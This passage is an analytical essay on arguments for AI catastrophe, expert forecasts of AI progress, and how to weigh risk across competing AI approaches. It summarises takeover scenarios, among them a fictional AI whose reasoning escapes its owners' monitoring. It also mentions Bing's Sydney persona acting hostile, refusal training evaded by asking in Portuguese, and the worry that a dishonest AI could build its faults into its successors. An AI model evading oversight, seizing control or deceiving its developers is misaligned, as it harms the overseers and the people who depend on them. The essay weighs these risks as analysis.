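- People. A change in who belongs to a field is less suspicious than the same person replacing one reason after another.
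- Confidence. Losing a reason should lower it, unless something else has raised it.
- Predictions. People who said in advance what would count against their view should react when it happens.

The test of confidence is easy to apply when people give numbers. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 percent chance of disaster from a sudden takeover and, independently, a 10 percent chance from misuse. Her total is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 percent. If she stops believing a sudden takeover could happen, her total should fall to 10 percent. If it stays at 28, she should be able to say which new danger makes up the difference.

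By the test Yudkowsky set in 2008, fairly smooth progress to human level counts against his view of takeoff, yet he became more pessimistic. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment and that MIRI's new strategy was therefore "death with dignity". He had other reasons for pessimism, since powerful AI seemed closer and was made of the opaque networks he had feared in 2008. But smooth progress should have reduced his pessimism somewhat, and he has not said by how much.

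The conclusion also changed, at least at MIRI. According to MIRI (2025), the institute worked until about 2022 mainly on technical research that would let people build superintelligence safely, and has since concentrated on warning people about the race to build it. It used to ask people to solve the safety problem before building superintelligence, and now it asks them not to build it.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

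Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case for stopping the development of superintelligence in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI through training without understanding the result, so a superintelligence would have strange aims that nobody chose. They say almost any such aims would give it reason to get rid of people, and humanity would have only one chance to get the first superintelligence right. They want international monitoring of anybody who owns more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

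The book became a New York Times bestseller and reached readers well beyond the old blogs. Huntington (2026), for example, reviewed it for *Family Medicine*, a journal for doctors. Some well-known bloggers recommended it though they were less certain of its main claim. Collier, who also worries about superintelligent AI, did not recommend it.

Collier complained that the technology had changed completely since 2008 while MIRI's story had not. The book treats the fact that developers grow AI as evidence that its values will be alien. But Yudkowsky already expected alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AI by hand. Collier says he expected them then because the machine's values would change as it improved itself.

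A MIRI researcher replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title). He remembered the old argument differently. In his account, nobody had known how to write down the right values, or a procedure that would find them. Yudkowsky's early essays support him. In one of them, the Outcome Pump gives its user a terrible result even though it never improves itself.

The reply also concedes that one reason for concern has changed. The book says little about the old claim that a machine with every human value except one could ruin the future. Yudkowsky explained that current methods are too crude to get that close to human values. He now expects an AI's preferences to look roughly right in situations like those in training and to go badly wrong elsewhere. Researchers can test this expectation on today's models.

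Collier also thought the book used evidence selectively. One of its examples is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023. She pointed out that jealousy is hardly an alien motive, and that developers have since made hostility like Sydney's very rare. The MIRI researcher answered that nobody knows whether Sydney felt anything like jealousy, and that models have many other faults.

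It is harder to explain why the faults of current models would carry over to a superintelligence if the remedies would not. The book argues that training often hides an ability without removing it. Companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around this by asking in Portuguese. This is a fair example of a shallow remedy, but a company that learns about such a gap can close it. A similar gap would be much more worrying in a system that could do irreversible harm before anyone noticed.

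Their longest disagreement was about the sudden jump. Collier wrote that the book depended on an intelligence explosion but barely defended the idea. The reply was that the book's fictional AI, Sable, deliberately takes over without one. Collier conceded that she had overstated her point but maintained that the story still needs some sharp break. Sable's owners leave it to think for sixteen hours, and during the night it starts to reason in a way their monitoring cannot follow. Another commenter answered that large training runs often combine several new methods at once, so such a night would not be very unusual.

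The MIRI researcher compared superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth, which engineers would get only one attempt to deflect, however much they knew about spacecraft. The comparison is partly right, because practicing on an AI that is able to take over the world would itself risk the world. But the danger of that single attempt depends on how much people have learned from weaker systems.

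Suppose there are ten more generations of AI, each with a 5 percent chance that safeguards which worked on the previous generation fail. If every failure were fatal, humanity would have a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving all ten. If people could recover from failures in the first eight, the chance would be 90 percent (0.95²). Neither figure is reassuring, but both are far from "everyone dies". For that outcome to be likely, the chance of failure would have to be very high in the final generations, despite everything learned before them.

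Collier and the MIRI researcher disagreed less than the book's title suggests. Collier said she would have agreed with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance of disaster. She also doubted that there is a fixed level of intelligence at which a machine can take over the world, because its success would depend on what people and other AIs do to stop it, and on slow processes such as laboratory experiments. The MIRI researcher said he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

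### Critics outside the community

Most of these people believed that superintelligence is possible and dangerous. Bareis and colleagues, who study the social effects of technology, examined how academic authors support that belief. In September 2024 they searched two large scholarly databases and found 233 publications. They removed duplicates, screened the rest by abstract and then by closer reading, and kept 81 papers. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

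They found that many of the papers treated AI as a rival to humans, and that a considerable number assumed it would become conscious or sentient without explaining how. The papers often gave probabilities and dates that looked more exact than the evidence allowed. Almost none discussed the chips, money, companies and politics that AI depends on.

The point about consciousness is a fair criticism of those papers, but it doesn't address the main arguments for AI risk. Wiener's bottle factory and Omohundro's chess robot cause harm without feeling anything. The review covers only peer-reviewed work, although Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They also rarely say how many papers had a given fault, so readers cannot tell how common each fault was.

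Their point about material conditions is much stronger, and it applies to the classic case too. Bostrom's relation between effort and difficulty does not include who owns the chips. Language models needed enormous numbers of chips, which is a large part of why a few rich companies lead the field and why MIRI now thinks governments could stop it. One of the few papers in the review that does consider material conditions is by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that limited resources and slower progress in hardware would hold back improvements in AI.

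Bareis and colleagues conclude that the feared futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible dangers that policymakers should prioritize. Their evidence does not establish this, because a claim may still be true even if 81 papers argue for it badly, and, as Ngo observed, one strong argument outweighs any number of weak ones.

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that critics of AI risk mostly made their case in newspapers and interviews, so they rebuilt three popular objections as formal arguments with numbered premises. One of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter calling for a pause.

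The best-known objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for this. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a better explanation for that than fear of extinction. Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed the bill about catastrophes. Politicians can therefore still deal with present harms, though they might have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Even if warnings about extinction do distract people, they could still be true.

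Another objection is that AI will cause disaster only through human carelessness or malice, so people should work on those faults instead. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every mistake counts as human weakness, the claim is true of all technology and is no help in understanding AI. People would also have to study the disasters to find out which weaknesses matter most.

The last objection is that people will have many opportunities to intervene. A superintelligence would need people to supply electricity and chips and to give it access to weapons, and its owners could switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think these opportunities would be of little use once the machine existed, because it could persuade people, earn money and find other ways to get what it needed. They are assuming it would have almost any ability the argument requires, which is what Collier objected to in MIRI's reasoning.

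The opportunities to act are more promising before the machine exists. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with the threat of an all-powerful doomsday computer is straightforward: "don't build one." Yudkowsky and Soares give the same advice. Pinker meant it as a reason not to worry, but they think several companies are already trying to build one and will not stop unless governments make them.

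## Forecasting which approach will succeed

Anyone who wants to prevent a dangerous superintelligence, or to make one safe, has to guess when it will arrive and what kind of machine it will be. Since 2012, researchers have collected thousands of experts' guesses about the date but have hardly ever asked which approach would produce superintelligence, even though many of the risk arguments depended more on the approach than on the date.

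### A survey that asked about methods

Michie's 1972 poll came close to asking which approach would succeed, with a question on what brain studies would contribute to machine intelligence. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about methods directly in a survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They sent a questionnaire to about 550 people: participants in conferences on the theory of AI and on general AI, members of a Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited living authors in the field. They got 170 responses. They first asked which approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose as many of 17 options as they liked.

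In Müller and Bostrom's survey, cognitive science came first, ticked by 48 percent of respondents. Neural networks got 40 percent, faster hardware 37, large datasets 36, whole brain emulation 29 and logic-based systems 21. Anyone who ticked neural networks, hardware and datasets had named the main ingredients of a language model, but Müller and Bostrom don't give the number who ticked all three. If respondents had ticked them independently, about 5 percent, or nine people, would have chosen all three. Text prediction and reinforcement learning were not on the list. About a third ticked "other methods currently completely unknown", which was a sensible answer but hard to act on.

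The average respondent ticked almost five options, and ticking one didn't commit anybody to the view that it would win, so these percentages are not probabilities. Some answers also look careless. For example, 18 percent ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", but only 4 percent said there would never be an even chance of such a machine. Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to make people think before they gave dates, and wrote that the particular options were not very important. They found no relevant connection between the approaches people ticked and the dates they gave.

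### Three surveys about dates

The best-known surveys of AI researchers mainly asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents instead got a similar question about when machines could take over every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, which went to people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) repeated most of the questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the third survey, which went to people who had published in six conferences and journals.

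| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| Fall 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in about fourteen months. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those fourteen months, so the researchers seem to have been reacting to language models more than anticipating them.

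The wording of the questions affected forecasts at least as much as the new models did. In 2023, respondents expected machines to be able to do every job about 70 years after they could do every task, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Respondents who were asked when there would be an even chance of machines doing every task said in 17 years, while the answers of those who were asked for the probability in particular years implied 34.

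Respondents also gave dates for specific tasks. In 2016 they expected AI to fold laundry as well as a clothing store employee in about 6 years. They expected it to match the best students in the Putnam, a hard undergraduate mathematics contest, in 34 years and to prove publishable theorems routinely in 43. In 2023 they still said only that machines would probably be able to fold laundry within ten years. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Less than three years later, OpenAI published a solution to one of those problems, Live Science reported.

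The researchers got the order wrong as well as the dates. Nobody asked them about methods, but their order would make sense if each skill needed its own engineering and the skills that people find hardest took the longest. It makes less sense for a system that learns from text, because text contains few examples of folding and a lot of mathematics.

### Contests about test scores

Forecasters can't check a prediction about 2060 soon enough to learn much from it. So in August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest in which he paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four tests as of June 30 of each of the next four years. The two most notable were MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams that range from high school to postgraduate level.

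Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported that the forecasters had underestimated progress on three of four tests of AI ability and safety. They had expected the best system to score 12.7 percent on MATH, but it scored 50.3 percent, roughly what they had predicted for 2025. On MMLU they had expected 57.1 percent and the result was 68 percent. Both results were in the far tails of their forecasts. Progress on a video test was also somewhat faster than they had predicted. Progress was slower than predicted only on the safety test, which measured how reliably a system recognizes images that somebody has altered to fool it.

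However, the 50.3 percent result, from Google's model Minerva, appeared on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7 percent, so the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high if the deadline had been a day earlier.

Steinhardt published his own predictions for the second year with his reasons, and he graded both in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023). His numbers were good, with the MATH result of 69.6 percent close to the middle of his range, but his reasons were only partly right. He had correctly expected larger models and better step-by-step reasoning to help, but he forgot that larger models usually get more training text as well. He also forgot that the next record holder might do less of something useful. The record went to a version of GPT-4 that had far less extra training on mathematics than Minerva. Mistakes like these can cancel out in a forecast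 of a score, but not in a forecast of which method will succeed.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a larger tournament from June to October 2022. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. They made predictions and tried to persuade one another. On the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, the two groups did equally well overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Language models did much better than participants had expected on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. Steinhardt noted that the superforecasters had at first given only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be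 above 55 percent.

Later forecasters made the same kind of mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its panel expected AI to score 14 percent on a test of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, an OpenAI model scored 33 percent on one set of the problems, though newer sets may be harder. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made several predictions in mid-January, and by early March its prediction about the length of software tasks was clearly too conservative.

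In all these contests, forecasters predicted scores or dates. They did not have to say which method would produce the result, so even a perfect record would not show that someone can predict which approach will succeed next.

### Why methods are harder to predict

Forecasters who extend a trend don't need to know how it will continue. Grace and colleagues argued in 2017 that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that long-term progress in computer hardware, solar energy and several other fields has been remarkably regular. Test scores can keep rising while researchers replace one method with another. A trend also provides many data points, whereas the leading approach to AI has changed only a few times since 1956.

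Forecasts of dates are also easier to combine than forecasts of approaches. If half of a group says 2040 and the other half says 2060, 2050 is a reasonable compromise, but nobody could build a compromise between logic and brain emulation. The group can still average the probabilities its members give to each approach, but only if someone asks for them.

People usually work on an approach because they believe in it. They then hear about its latest successes from colleagues, while much of what they know about rival approaches may be out of date. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 46 percent of respondents from the conferences on general AI selected whole brain emulation, but none of the highly cited authors did. Those conferences took place in Oxford, where Bostrom and Sandberg had written their plan for emulation, so some of its supporters may have attended for that reason. The results of a poll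 of experts about methods therefore depend partly on which experts are asked. Polling the whole field would not solve this problem, because jobs and grants go to whichever approach is already leading.

Success also looks more predictable afterward than it did before. In a discussion among readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, one recalled leaving an AI doctoral program in 2016 because deep learning seemed like a fad, and was amazed at how hard it can be to foresee what later seems obvious. People look for the experts who got it right and may credit them with too much insight. If 1,000 researchers each picked one of ten approaches at random, about 100 would be right. About ten would be right twice in a row, and they would seem to have exceptional foresight.

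Finally, a vaguer forecast about an approach is more likely to come true but less useful. Good predicted in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use artificial neural circuits. That is right if "neural networks" counts as an approach, but he did not predict a network that starts by learning to continue text. A safety researcher who knew in 2008 only that neural networks would succeed would not have known that these networks could soon discuss ethics in English, or that people would try to supervise them by reading their reasoning.

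### Are reasoning models still language models?

The same problem makes it hard to say whether the language-model approach is still winning. Reasoning models are first trained to predict text and use much the same kind of network as GPT-3, so they fit the usual definition of a language model. Agents, which are these models connected to tools, fit it too.

A growing part of current AIs' ability comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct results. DeepMind trained its game-playing systems the same way. One Astral Codex Ten reader agreed that language models have built-in limits but thought that current AIs are no longer language models. Someone who predicted in 2015 that reinforcement learning would produce general AI and someone who bet on training with text could both claim today's agents as a success.

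A risk argument depends less on what people call the machine than on whether its important properties have changed. Arguments based on imitation apply less well to a model that has had long training with rewards. But such a model still understands ordinary instructions, which DeepMind's Atari program never did. A risk argument about current agents therefore has to use evidence about systems that combine imitation with reward training, since neither older category describes them.

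### Adding up the risk

Somebody who is unsure which approach will win can still estimate the total risk. The formula is

P(disaster) = Σ P(approach i wins) × P(disaster if approach i wins)

The sum runs over all the approaches. They must not overlap, and their chances of winning must add up to 100 percent. The next table uses invented numbers to show how a person's estimate might have changed after language models succeeded.

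| Approach | Chance of winning, before | Chance of winning, after | Risk if it wins | Share of total risk, before | Share of total risk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI | 30% | 2% | 5% | 1.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Reward-trained agents | 30% | 15% | 20% | 6 points | 3 points |
| Whole brain emulation | 20% | 3% | 5% | 1 point | 0.15 points |
| Language models | 20% | 80% | 10% | 2 points | 8 points |
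| Total | 100% | 100% | | 10.5% | 11.25% |

This person was badly wrong about which approach would succeed, yet their estimate of the total risk has hardly changed, because the most dangerous approach and the two safest have all become less likely. Someone can therefore reasonably keep their conclusion about risk after a big surprise about method, provided they have recalculated the risk.

The result depends on the assumed risk from language models, however. If that risk were 2 percent instead of 10, the surprise would lower the total from 8.9 to 4.85 percent. If it were 20 percent, the surprise would raise the total from 12.5 to 19.25 percent. Each extra percentage point of risk from language models added 0.2 points to the total before the surprise and adds 0.8 afterward, so evidence about how language models behave has become four times as important to this person.

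The labels can also distort the total. Suppose the person decides that half of the 80 percent belongs under reward-trained agents, because developers use so much reinforcement learning, and assigns that half a 20 percent risk. The total rises to 15.25 percent, even though the expected systems are the same. A better method is to directly estimate the risk from text-trained models that receive heavy reward training.

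The researchers in the three surveys changed their estimates of risk much less than their forecast dates. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They may have done a calculation like the one above, but it seems more likely that many of them picked a small round number. In 2022 the median was 5 percent for extinction or similar disempowerment from AI in general, but 10 percent for the same outcome from a failure to control AI, even though the general case includes this one.

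### Will another approach replace language models?

Several prominent researchers think that an approach other than language models will be necessary, but they disagree about what is missing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes some of their positions. LeCun and the computer scientist Jacob Browning argued in 2023 that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, however long it was trained. They wanted machines to learn by interacting with the world. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton also want agents to learn from experience, using "data that is generated by the agent interacting with its environment". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that AI will have to return to symbolic reasoning.

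In a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, 76 percent of 475 researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general intelligence. The question concerned scaling alone, but developers also change their methods. The 76 percent would include both a researcher who thought language models needed one more component and one who wanted to start over with a design based on the brain. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how different the next approach will be.

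Brookings sided with the doubters in July 2025, writing that scaling up training had hit a wall and that there was no evidence of AI agents approaching the research ability of an ordinary human technician. Both claims are now out of date, since the leading laboratories delegate much of their research to agents.

The ARC-AGI tests are better evidence about the critics' argument because they were designed to measure how well a machine deals with something new. The second version consists of visual puzzles in which the machine must work out a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on it in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026. In the third version, the machine plays small, unfamiliar games without being told the rules or the aim. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under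 1 percent. Eight months later, the foundation verified a score of 100 percent for Astra.

Astra reached that score with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent. With either setup, current systems can learn to handle small worlds they have never seen. This is strong evidence against the view that a model that began with text could not do so. It is weaker evidence against Sutton's view, because developers have added a lot of learning from rewards. LeCun's claim about systems trained on language alone may be true, but the leading systems are no longer trained that way.

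The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a different objection, which Astral Codex Ten readers discussed at length. He argues that a system that learned by imitation cannot become a true continual learner, one that keeps acquiring knowledge and skills for as long as it works. Developers normally fix a model's connection strengths before release, so the model can use whatever is in its input or its notes, but the network itself doesn't change even after a year of use. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't settle whether Byrnes is right, because a model can keep everything it needs for a short game in its input.

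One reader replied that the obstacle may be cost more than ability. The network does keep learning during reward training, and developers could let it continue after release, but each customer would need a separate copy and would have to start again whenever a better model came out. While new models appear every few months, developers have little reason to do this. Another reader pointed out that slow continual learning would be nearly useless. If a person needs to see a task 5 or 10 times, a machine that learns 100 times as slowly needs 500 or 1,000 demonstrations. Both replies are plausible, but nobody has yet shown a leading model that learns a job over many months as a good employee does, so Byrnes may be right.

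If language models do reach a limit, the same companies will probably use their money, chips and researchers to look for something better. A person can therefore doubt language models without doubting the risk. If the person in the invented example moves 40 percentage points of probability from language models to an unknown approach that is just as dangerous, the total risk stays at 11.25 percent. It falls only if the new approach is safer, although a delay would also give people more time to prepare.

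### A forecast for 2027

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published a forecast that leaves much less room for another approach. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define this as a system so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In the 2016 survey, researchers had expected their own job to be automated in 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied.

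The new forecast relies heavily on a report by METR, which spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news story, gives the details. METR estimated that Anthropic's combined score on many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the extra speed. Since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's contribution makes progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. With the lowest estimate, 1.1, the same guess gives only 1.08, which would hardly justify a new forecast. METR concluded that growth in training computation could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of the report omits the evidence for this.

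Lifland and colleagues then projected when the superhuman researcher will arrive in several ways. If AI's skill at choosing research directions keeps improving linearly at the recent rate, it arrives between July and the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The similar dates are somewhat reassuring, but the methods are not independent, since they all extend recent trends and several use information from the same company.

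The group's detailed model gave the earliest date, February 2027. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had assigned a probability of under 4 percent to a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. To get the new date, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. This is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is basically sound, but METR's estimate had just given them a reason to doubt that it was. They looked for the mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

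The forecasts in the AI 2027 scenario looked too fast and then too slow within about a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. By November they thought the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

Other experts expect much slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that general AI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The panel used a demanding definition, which required a system to outperform excellent professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. But the definition can't explain the whole gap, because AI Futures was also predicting systems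 that can do all such work. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and had a record of underestimating AI. For example, its median expert expected the longest software task that models could complete with 80 percent reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

Some people are more alarmed than AI Futures. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that many others remain skeptical. On the evidence up to December 2026, the panel's date of 2050 looks too late. 2027 is possible, but that date rests on one estimate of a very recent change.

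If AI Futures is right, systems based on language models will design their successors, as Good expected machines to do. They might discover the continual learner or the world-exploring agent that the critics want. LeCun or Byrnes could then be right about the final design but wrong to think that language models were a detour. Aligning today's models would still be very important, because a dishonest AI doing research could build its faults into any kind of successor.

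### Planning for a wrong guess

Safety researchers who don't know which approach will win can sometimes reduce risk more by working on one approach than by working on problems common to all of them. Suppose one method would halve the risk from language models and do nothing about other designs, while another would cut the risk from every design by a fifth. With the earlier chances in the invented table, the first method lowers the total risk by 1 percentage point and the second by 2.1. With the later chances, the first lowers it by 4 points and the second by only 2.25. If the total risk stays near 11 percent, the specialized method is better as long as language models have more than about a 45 percent chance of winning. Researchers can also test it on existing machines, which MIRI could not do with its work on ideal agents.

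Safety research that assumes one kind of AI is dangerous mainly when people forget the assumption. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only if the model does its important reasoning in words. Tests before release are most informative when the network does not change afterward. If systems that keep learning after release replace today's models, these tests will go out of date, as they would have with Samuel's checkers program. A research team should write down such assumptions at the start, name the evidence that would show they are wrong, and decide who will look for it.

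Forecasters could help by asking about a system's properties instead of its name, since a question like "Will language models lead to general AI?" invites an argument about words. It is easier to check whether the leading system in 2030 will start with text prediction, whether its connection strengths will change while it works, and whether people will be able to follow its reasoning. Grace and colleagues asked some questions about properties in 2023. Only 20 percent of their respondents gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to learn an AI system's true reasons for a choice. About 82 percent thought it likely that at least some of the best systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Safety researchers can use answers like these whatever kind of system is built. Even simple events need careful definitions, though. *Hurtling through 2026* describes a prediction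 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Its writer thought the prediction had clearly failed, then found that the case was more ambiguous.

Another lesson Steinhardt drew from his contest was to leave room for "other" options. A third of Müller and Bostrom's respondents did so by ticking unknown methods. A funder might do so by reserving a tenth of its budget for designs that few people currently take seriously, and reviewing the share every year. Most of that money will probably produce nothing useful, but a field with several people working on each design will not have to start from zero if one succeeds.

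Some precautions depend very little on how an AI system is designed. A company can limit what the system can access, protect its computers from theft, report accidents and let outsiders investigate, whether the system is a neural network or a brain emulation. These measures might not contain a superintelligence, but they would help with the weaker systems that come before it.

Chip controls are less general than they look. MIRI's proposed limit on unmonitored chips relies on the assumption that dangerous AI will need far more computing power than the limit allows. This is a good assumption for language models as companies now train them. But a method that learned as efficiently as a human brain might need much less, and inspectors enforcing a treaty with a permanently fixed limit would then be monitoring the wrong buildings.
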